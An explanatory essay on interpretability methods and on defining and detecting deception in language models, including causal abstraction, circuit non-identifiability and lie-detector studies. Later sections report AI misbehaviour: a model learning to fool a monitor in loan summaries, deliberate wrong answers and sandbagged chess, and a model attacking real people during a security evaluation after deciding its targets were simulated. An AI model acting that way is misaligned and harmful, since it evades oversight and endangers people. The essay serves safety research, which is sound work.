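h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

that outputs 1 if h₁ − 30h₂ is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0.

| a, b | P, Q | R, S | h₁, h₂ | h₁ − 30h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 11, 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 21, 1 | −9 | 0 |

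The network and both algorithms always give the same output, so we can't determine which algorithm the network uses by testing inputs and outputs. But suppose the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0. In algorithm B, copying S from the source changes it from 1 to 0. R is also 0, so the output becomes 0. In algorithm A, both variables have the same values on the two inputs, so copying either one changes nothing. In the network, copying h₁ changes it from 11 to 10 and copying h₂ leaves it 0, so the output stays 1, as it does in algorithm A.

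With four possible base inputs, four source inputs and two variables, there are 32 interventions that copy a single variable. If h₁ stands for P and h₂ for Q, the network agrees with algorithm A on all 32. If h₁ and h₂ stand for R and S, in either order, it agrees with algorithm B on 20, an accuracy of 62.5%. Since the wrong algorithm can score this high, a middling accuracy is weak evidence that a network implements a given algorithm.

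In trained networks, information about one variable is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function φ to the hidden state, replace part of the result with the corresponding part from the source run, and then undo φ. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers found no sets of neurons that corresponded to those two checks, but they found a good correspondence after rotating the activation space.

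### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly simple choice for φ. If φ can be any invertible function, algorithm B also fits the XOR network perfectly. Suppose φ turns h₁ and h₂ into two new numbers, r and s, where R is 1 only when r = 1 and S is 1 only when s = 1. Each cell of this table contains the pair (h₁, h₂) that φ maps to that cell's r and s.

| | s = 0 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | (0, 0), from input 0, 0 | (11, 0), from input 0, 1 |
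| r = 1 | (10, 0), from input 1, 0 | (50, 0), from no input |
| r = 2 | (21, 1), from input 1, 1 | (60, 0), from no input |

The pairs (50, 0) and (60, 0) never occur when the network runs normally, so they are free to use, and they are in the table only because they make the network output 1. Copying s from input 1, 0 into input 0, 1 now moves us from the top right cell to the top left one. The network receives the hidden state (0, 0) and outputs 0, as algorithm B predicts. All 32 interventions match the algorithm's predictions.

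No linear φ could do this. Suppose the base input is 0, 0. Algorithm B predicts that copying R from input 1, 0 changes the output to 1, while copying it from input 0, 1 leaves the output at 0. But the hidden state for 0, 1 is exactly 1.1 times the hidden state for 1, 0. Under a linear map, whatever we copy is also 1.1 times as large, so it shifts h₁ − 30h₂ in the same direction, and the two outputs must be the same.

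Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function in each layer, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under a few further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Different inputs must produce different hidden states in every layer, and every output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

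The XOR example shows why the assumptions about hidden states matter. If h₁ were 10a + 10b, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same hidden state, and no map could recover R from it. Without spare hidden states that make the network output 1, there would be nothing to put in the two empty cells.

The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps became much less accurate in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the two checks are no longer there. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, but they also reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

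The next experiment used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had a single inner variable for the order of the names, which determines whether to answer with the first name or the second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet with nonlinear maps, accuracy was 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. A random network can produce either name from some hidden state, so a sufficiently flexible map can learn the task by learning which state to insert, even though the network hasn't learned it.

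Some maps still could not be found. One algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object and works out the rest in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. When the IOI sentences used for training and testing had no names in common, accuracy on the test sentences was low.

### Rocks, walls and restricted maps

Philosophers had already encountered this problem. In 1988, Putnam, who by then had given up functionalism, argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer program. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If a program goes through states A, B and A, we can call the rock's first state "A", its second "B" and its third "A", and under that labeling the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly suggested that the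 wall behind him was running a word processor. If everything has every causal organization, functional labels can't distinguish one thing from another.

David Chalmers replied that to implement a program, an object must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it didn't receive, and separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. The rock meets neither requirement, because the labels only cover what actually happened. But the strange map for the XOR network meets both, because interchange interventions test what would have happened under other conditions, and R and S each have their own number. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the result of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger version of the old argument.

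The network still differs from the rock, because someone who knows φ can use it to control the network's output exactly as algorithm B predicts, while relabeling a rock's states gives no control over anything. For this reason, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such claim of implementation is a good explanation. If a child really solves the pairs task by checking each pair, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows instead of faces, but a map that fits only the examples used to build it supports no such prediction.

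This distinction is reasonable, but people who label a component want an explanation, so they still need to know which maps to allow.

Linear maps are the usual choice, and some evidence supports them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's ability to do the IOI task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Networks can also store information nonlinearly, as researchers have found in some small recurrent networks.

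Linear maps can also be too permissive. Give the XOR network a third hidden number, h₃ = a, that has no effect on the output. Then define

r = 10h₃ − 14h₂

s = h₁ − 10h₃ − 16h₂

These add up to h₁ − 30h₂, so the output is 1 whenever r + s is greater than 0. With R = 1 when r = 10 and S = 1 when s = 11, algorithm B again passes every test, although the map is now linear and the network computes its output exactly as before. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so there are many linear maps to choose from, and more than one algorithm may fit.

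A better restriction might come from Harding, who would only count probes that could plausibly reflect how the rest of the network reads the activation. The output of the XOR network doesn't depend on h₃, so a map that needs h₃ to find R is a poor candidate. The restriction also fits functionalism, on which what a state causes is part of its role. But Harding leaves open how to decide which probes are plausible, and that decision will be much harder in a large model, where later layers can read almost anything in some nonlinear way.

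Testing on new inputs is easier. It exposed the maps that failed on unfamiliar names, but it can't help with XOR, which has only four inputs. Researchers must also decide which new inputs a correct label should cover.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, that interchange intervention accuracy measures only the final output, so a perfect score can hide errors in the intermediate variables. They tested more than 30 measures on ten systems with known explanations, using both the correct explanations and deliberately wrong ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished correct explanations from wrong ones, and only when they included interventions on the parts that the explanation leaves out. But the researchers built the maps by hand, so their results don't show how flexible a learned map should be.

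Anyone who reports that a network implements an algorithm should therefore say what kind of map they used and how accurate it was on new inputs. They should also run the same search for a map on a network with random weights. If the accuracy is just as high there, then high accuracy is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

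## Realism, on which a label names a structure in the network

Realists about labels think a network uses a particular algorithm regardless of which maps researchers can fit to it. On this view, the label "name mover" works like the word "kidney". Kidneys filtered blood long before anyone knew what they did, and any test for whether an organ is a kidney can give the wrong answer.

The website Mechanistic Validity takes a moderate version of this position. It holds that circuits are real computational structures, that the methods for finding them are fallible, and that a disagreement between two methods is evidence. An operationalist would say instead that the two methods define two different circuits. According to the site's *Design Principles*, a disagreement can mean that one method is flawed, that the methods respond to different real properties, or that nobody has defined the label well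 enough.

Earlier sections contain an example of each: the copying test with a missing token, the different IOI circuits under zero and mean ablation, and the different uses of "lying" by Huan and colleagues and by Pandey. In the last case, a realist can say that "lying head" doesn't name anything yet. Realism allows that some labels may turn out to name nothing, as "phlogiston" did.

The Mechanistic Validity site is unsigned, and its principles are more reliable than its facts. Its example of a second method that identifies 20 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit is hypothetical. Its *The Five Validity Types* says that no published paper has earned its top grade, "Validated", but its *Case Studies* gives that grade to an account of how a small transformer does modular addition.

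### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem much earlier, since nobody can observe a trait like anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a trait a construct, meaning an attribute that people are assumed to have and that a test is assumed to reflect. A test has construct validity if it measures its construct.

They didn't think a stated test was usually enough to define a construct. For example, someone who thinks of hunger as a bodily need can't accept Tolman's definition of it as the time since the last feeding, because that ignores how much energy the animal has used.

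In their made-up example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as academic ambition. The test also correlates with how tense friends consider the students (0.45) and with how badly the students think while receiving painful electric shocks (0.55). It has almost no correlation with their social class or career aims, although a test of ambition would be expected to correlate with both. Each result could have come out differently, so together they support the anxiety interpretation much better than the sweating does alone.

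Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. Mechanistic Validity calls "induction head" a good example of a label with such a network. The label connects an attention pattern, a previous-token head in an earlier layer, better predictions on repeated text, and a sudden change during training. Some of these connections are weaker in large models than Mechanistic Validity suggests, but researchers can at least test each one separately. A circuit supported only by the behavior that led to its discovery has no such connections.

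People can also keep a construct after they stop relying on the test that introduced it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot or cold. The readings then proved more consistent than touch, and a theory of moving particles eventually explained why mercury expands. Now, when a thermometer and a hand disagree, we trust the thermometer. Similarly, researchers replaced the label "negative name mover", which came from IOI sentences, with "copy suppression".

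A failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. If two tests of the same construct don't correlate, either test could be at fault, or the construct could be. Likewise, if ablating a head has no effect, the head may not belong to the circuit, the ablation may be unsuitable, or the prompts may not engage the circuit. Psychologists haven't solved this problem either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

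### When agreement between methods is evidence

Two methods can agree because they measure the same thing or because they share a bias. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed distinguishing these cases by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

One of their examples uses data from 1934, when schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word test's measure of courtesy. The word test was unreliable, which explains some of the gap. Still, the ratings seem to have reflected the method more than the traits, perhaps because children who liked a classmate rated that classmate highly on everything. Someone who had only the ratings might have concluded that courteous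 children are honest.

Campbell and Fiske required two measurements of the same trait by different methods to correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by different methods. They also wanted the two same-trait measurements to correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. They thought most tests of individual differences would fail this stricter standard.

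Interpretability researchers can make the same comparison with tasks instead of traits. In a constructed example, a model has 144 attention heads, and each method lists the ten heads most important for completing names and the ten most important for completing dates. The table shows how many heads each pair of lists shares. Two random lists would share 0.7 heads on average.

| Lists compared | Zero ablation and mean ablation | Patching and weight inspection |
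|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 8 | 6 |
| Different tasks, different methods | 7 | 0 |
| Different tasks, same method | 7 for each method | 2 for patching, 1 for weights |

The two kinds of ablation agree more than patching and weight inspection do, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Of the eight heads they share for names, seven are also on both lists for dates, and only one is specific to names. The seven may be a bottleneck that many computations pass through, so removing them would harm any task. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* points out that a bottleneck is necessary for all of those computations without carrying out any one of them. Patching and weight inspection share only six heads for names, but none of the six is important for dates.

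Mechanistic Validity accepts patching and a classifier based on weights as independent methods, but not zero and mean ablation. If two methods are independent, the site's rule of thumb is to count a Jaccard similarity above 0.6 as strong agreement. This similarity is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the example, the two ablations reach 8/12, or 0.67, while patching and weight inspection reach 6/14, or 0.43. A researcher who applied the threshold without checking for independence would wrongly trust the two ablations over the independent pair.

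Campbell and Fiske say that independence is a matter of degree. Even in the better pair, both methods assume that the units are attention heads, so neither would find a mechanism made of MLP neurons.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Realists expect good evidence to converge on one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation by trying every circuit in very small networks, so an imperfect search can't explain what they found. *Mechanistic Validity* gets the paper's title wrong and misdescribes it as a comparison of several circuit-finding algorithms.

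Their main example is a network they trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They looked for explanations in two ways.

They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections from the network and ran what remained by itself. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, working from the inputs upwards. A gate fits a neuron if some threshold separates the activations for which the gate should output 1 from those for which it should output 0. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

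They also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that could stand for its variables. A mapping counted as perfect if it passed every interchange intervention. They tried two algorithms, which are the same as A and B in the previous section except that one variable is negated. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, so both algorithms fit the same network. This happened even though they assigned whole neurons to variables instead of using the elaborate maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

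Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Among networks with at least one explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Realists can take a little hope from this result, because language models learn many tasks with the same weights.

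The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these, joined to all of the earlier layers, is a circuit for the whole task, so size alone doesn't make the circuit unique. But the part they searched had only three neurons per layer, and having so many circuits might be a peculiarity of small, easy problems.

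### How different the explanations are

Less is undecided than the counts suggest. Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues list for a second XOR network are nearly the same.

One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations, which fall into six groups of four. Interpretations in the same group agree on each neuron's value for every input and disagree only about combinations of values that never occur. For example, neuron p is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and neuron q is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A later neuron that reads p and q can be interpreted as "p or q" or as "p". These two gates differ only when p is 0 and q is 1, which no input produces. A researcher could still force those values and see what the later neuron does.

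The six groups differ in where they put the thresholds. The activation of a first-layer neuron in this circuit falls into one of three ranges, depending on whether neither, one or both inputs are 1. A logic gate has only two values, so each interpretation has to merge the middle range with one of the others. A realist could reasonably say that the neuron registers how many inputs are 1, and that the rival interpretations each describe this only partially.

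The search that started from algorithms was more selective in this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a perfect mapping. One uses OR and NAND (NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1). Another uses their opposites, NOR and AND, at the same neurons, so it is the same explanation with 0 and 1 swapped. The remaining two add redundant steps. Algorithm B, which any full list of such formulas should include, did not fit. The evidence here seems to favor one algorithm but not one location, because either of two neurons can serve as OR.

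This reply works less well for the first network, where both algorithms passed. It also leaves open which of the 85 circuits is correct, although a realist might answer that the intact network runs many of them at once.

### Random networks and redundant pathways

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

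*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which comes partly from the same laboratory as the XOR study, proposes a control for networks. Researchers repeat their whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights and compute

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them score at least as high as the real network. With 20 copies, none of which score as high, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

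One experiment trained probes on BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did far better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random copies in any layer. Random layers still pass on information about which words a review contains, and those words are often enough to predict whether it is positive. In Pythia-160M, a probe for the coordinates of places beat the random copies by a clear margin in the last layers, but the vectors for the place names already contained much of the geography before the first layer ran.

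Realists should welcome this control because it detects structures that training didn't create. But it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem and calls it non-identifiability.

Its smallest example resembles the twin network from the section on IOI. Components A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one copy is 1. The output is always right whether a researcher keeps only A, only B, or both, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits eliminates the pair but gives no reason to choose between A and B, which have identical roles. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test with B eliminates the circuit with only A, which leaves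 the pair as the only correct explanation.

The paper favors a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is a model that is useful for some purpose. Realists can keep their view, according to the paper, but anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that excludes the others.

### Unstated assumptions

Whether the evidence excludes other explanations often depends on unstated assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) give examples in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. A patching study may assume that the patch doesn't open a route that is normally inactive. A sparse-autoencoder study may assume that its features are the model's own units and not one of many possible ways to divide the activations. A large patching effect or successful steering doesn't test either assumption.

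Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and related methods. None had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the measure separate from the causal claim.

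In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 made the same substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so the finding that none of the 30 papers had an assumptions section means very little. Agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

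The first audit is better evidence, although one person did all the coding and the papers weren't chosen at random. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads for IOI, but the published circuit has 26.

Their recommendation doesn't depend on the exact counts. They want researchers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. This would help with Cronbach and Meehl's problem, because a failed test is easier to interpret when readers know which assumptions it relied on.

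### How realists can reply

Realists can ask for more kinds of evidence. *Mechanistic Validity* holds that no single high score validates a claim about a circuit. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes checking whether a mechanism persists when irrelevant wording changes, stays inactive in similar cases where it shouldn't apply, leaves other abilities intact, and does better than simple alternatives.

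There is some evidence that such tests can confirm the right answer, at least when it is already known. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from earlier research. The circuits deliberately built into a model met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

If one of the candidate explanations is exactly right, each new test either rules out some of the others or leaves the list unchanged. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over most scientists because they can record every activation and intervene anywhere in the network. But in a large network, they may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidates, especially if a backup pathway is active only in some contexts.

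Another way to choose between explanations is by simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different one. Simplicity fails more clearly with mirror-image circuits like A and B, because they are equally simple.

Simplicity is only one of the explanatory virtues, the qualities scientists use to choose between theories that fit the same data. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a target for these virtues. They argue that the steps a trained network takes from input to output are already an explanation of its behavior, and that each network has only one such "ur-explanation". An account is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily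 faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

Realists want an explanation to match a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. Block's lookup table could match a person's replies perfectly and still be explanatorily unfaithful. A complete list of the network's weights would match every activation, but nobody would learn much from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations to compress what the network does into something people can understand. Any short account leaves something out, and two accounts can leave out different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. If the conjecture is false, a network could have a definite structure for which we have no useful label.

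Realists can also limit their commitment to what the surviving explanations have in common. Mechanistic Validity recommends reporting the "robust core", the components that appear in every known faithful circuit. This is a good way to avoid overclaiming, but it fails when components are redundant. In the example with A and B, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B share no components, so the core is empty even though both pathways are real. Describing how the alternatives relate would be more accurate than listing what they share.

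### Could deception be one of these structures?

Even if some circuits are real, deception may not correspond to one. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) distinguishes algorithmic descriptions of a system, which cover the steps and variables inside it, from intentional descriptions, which cover what it believes and wants. Calling a system strategically deceptive is an intentional description, because it implies that the system acts on beliefs about what its actions will cause and what others will think. Interpretability research has mostly produced algorithmic descriptions, and Angelou and Smith consider several ways the two kinds could be related.

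The most convenient structure for a label to name would be a single variable that matches it. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal to answer, so a measurement along that direction can replace the statement "the model has decided to refuse." If deception also had a single matching variable, "deception feature" would be a good label for a component. Angelou and Smith think that many plans for detecting deception implicitly assume it does.

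Deception could also be a combination of simpler states, such as a model of the world, a model of the system itself, a model of the user, long-term goals, and reasoning that the system keeps hidden. Most of these have honest uses. A good tutor needs to know what a student wrongly believes, so ablating the component that tracks the user's beliefs might stop the deception but would also harm the tutoring. A test that accepts only components specific to deception would reject every part of such a mechanism, even though the mechanism was real. The label would have to apply to the way the parts work together.

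A network may instead have redundant or overlapping mechanisms. It might store the same fact in several ways, or use different algorithms for different phrasings of a question. Removing one mechanism would then do little, and a detector built on one could miss deception that used another.

Finally, there may be no separable part at all. Angelou and Smith mention a chess program that searches through possible moves and replies. Its knowledge that one move is better than another lies in the whole search, not in any one fact about the algorithm. The example is imperfect because many chess programs end their search by storing a score for each move, and one could read the preference there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a better example, in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the rival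 program played, although none of its code was about bringing the queen out early.

They also borrow a story from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way all of these are organized, so the visitor is wrong to look for one more building. Looking for a component that is the deception could be the same kind of mistake.

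A realist can accept this and still hold that Oxford has a university. In the same way, "this model is deceiving its user" could be true of a model that contains no deception circuit. Realism about deception and realism about a deception circuit are separate claims, and evidence against the circuit is not necessarily evidence that the model is honest.

The failed steering in *The Secret Agenda* is compatible with all four possibilities, including that the network has a single deception variable and none of the labelled features matched it.

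One reader objected in the comments that the argument's standard is too high. The reader argued that some algorithm must let a chess program recognize a good move, even if that algorithm has no simple description, and that narrowing its location to half of the network would be progress. The reader also suggested a more modest detector that would compare what a model believes with what it says, since models that never lied on purpose wouldn't deceive strategically either.

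Smith replied that a belief such as "Paris is in France" might well be a simple variable, but this is harder to assume for "this safeguard is adequate". Such a detector would also miss a model that tells people what they want to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true. Smith conceded that the original post may have been too confident in doubting that more interpretability results would lead to a reliable detector. Smith also conceded that a probe trained on examples of bad behavior might work even if nobody solves the problem. But people would still have to decide which examples count as lying, and they usually decide this by behavior.

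## Which definition a safety claim about deception needs

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use usually needs a more specific answer than whether it contains a deception circuit. They may want to know whether:

- the model deceives people in a given setting,
- an internal signal will show when it is deceiving someone,
- removing a component stops the deception,
- retraining has removed the model's disposition to deceive, or
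- the model has no mechanism for deception.

These claims need different kinds of definition, and good evidence for one of them may be nearly irrelevant to another.

### The model deceives in a given setting

This claim is about what the model does, so it doesn't require any particular internal structure. If a chatbot flatters its users or gives patients false information, a behavioral definition is enough, because people can count how often it happens and train the model to do it less. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, leaves flattery out of its scope for this reason.

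Their subject is strategic deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief to reach a goal. This definition is functional. The model has to make a statement because of its effect on the listener's beliefs, but any components can bring that about.

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its appearance. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, but perhaps it has only learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe, and is the only one of the three who is clearly deceiving strategically. One can test whether the dog is too by changing what its owner believes. If it goes on whining at an obviously skeptical owner, it is probably following a habit.

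Researchers can test models in the same way, by changing what the listener knows or what the model stands to gain. Without such tests, a model's behavior is often ambiguous. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to summarize the other applicants' files more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

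If a model makes false statements under pressure regardless of what the listener knows, the two tests don't contradict each other. The model is unreliable in that setting, and "strategic" is probably the wrong word for its behavior.

### Why clear examples are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have too few examples they can confidently call strategic deception. Assistants trained to be honest have rarely deceived anyone without encouragement, so most experiments put the model in a fictional situation. The paper's case studies show that the results of these experiments are hard to label.

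MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but also narrated the scene, with lines such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK counts the answer as dishonest, though the model seems to have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but the smaller Gemma model judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

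The insider-trading experiment has a similar problem. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha, and the manager it lies to is a character in the same story. It is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone outside the story.

In another test, the user asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and required a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". A model that was trying to fool the user would be unlikely to announce it. Gemma may have been trying to refuse within the one-letter format.

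A prompt may also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even after the user said it could stop role-playing. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini returned to its real identity after the same message. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. The result gives some support to that conclusion, but Gemini might also treat a plain statement of identity as a firmer instruction than a request to pretend.

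However, role play doesn't make bad behavior harmless. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

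That advice works for claims about what a model does in a given setting. It helps less with building a detector for strategic deception, because that still requires knowing whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

### An internal signal will show when it deceives

The signal can have a simple operational definition, such as a probe's score above a threshold. Deception needs a separate definition, or the claim would be true by definition. The claim also covers future cases, so we need some reason to expect the signal to work on them. The best reason would be that deception involves the same internal process each time. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogating people, which works to the extent that liars tend to be under stress.

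Poor labels can make a good detector look bad. In a constructed example, researchers have 100 transcripts that they have labelled deceptive, but in 30 of them the model is only playing a role. They test three detectors:

| | Flags among the 70 real cases | Flags among the 30 role plays | Score according to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Detector B | 70 | 30 | 100% |
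| Detector C | 45 | 30 | 75% |

Detector A is perfect but gets the lowest score. Detector C scores higher even though it misses more than a third of the real deception. If the researchers keep adjusting their detector until it scores 100%, they will have trained it to flag role play.

Labels can also miss deception. In another MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks about them. The model admitted there was a pest problem but invented reassuring details. MASK labelled this response honest because it only checks whether the model denied that the staff knew about the rodents.

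In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put a lot of effort into labelling. They asked a model a question neutrally and took its answer as its belief, then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a user's wrong opinion. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the right answer. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings from eight model families.

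They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about transcripts with half of the lie types, and tested them on the other half. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help.

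The detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on models that denied having an ability in a task with text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose. But detectors trained on factual lies did poorly on role play. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting.

They also suggest that some of the responses counted as lies weren't lies. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that wrote the justification had no access to the star's influence, the model wasn't hiding anything. The detectors may therefore have failed because they learned the wrong thing, or because the 12 settings have no single feature in common to learn, and the study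 can't show which.

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, had already tested detectors on four open-weight models in seven settings, which differ in the reason for lying and what the lie is about. The benchmark defines lying as saying something the model believes is false, which avoids the question of intent. Hopkins and colleagues summarize its result much as they do their own, saying that detectors fail to generalize across types of lie.

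*Telling FIBS* is newer and reports more favorable results. Like *Liars' Bench*, it targets statements the model believes are false. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of which contain enough information to show whether the model's statement was false. They then tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, nobody could have used the transcripts to tell which model was lying, but a probe reading the activations reached an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

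This is good evidence that an internal signal can reveal some lies that a reader would miss. The two studies differ in many ways, including the amount of data and whether the detector reads activations, so it is hard to tell why only one succeeded. *Telling FIBS* also does not try to detect intent or true but misleading statements, so a model that deceives by omission could pass.

Even those error rates would be a problem if lies were rare. Suppose one denial in 1,000 is a lie. In 100,000 denials, the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag about 3,000 honest denials, so only about 3% of the denials it flagged would be lies. With a higher threshold, the probe would flag fewer honest denials but miss more lies.

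Smith and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require labels. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is providing useful information. The detector might still have learned something about the game, such as who is playing the werewolf, instead of something about lying, so the researchers would want to repeat the test with other games.

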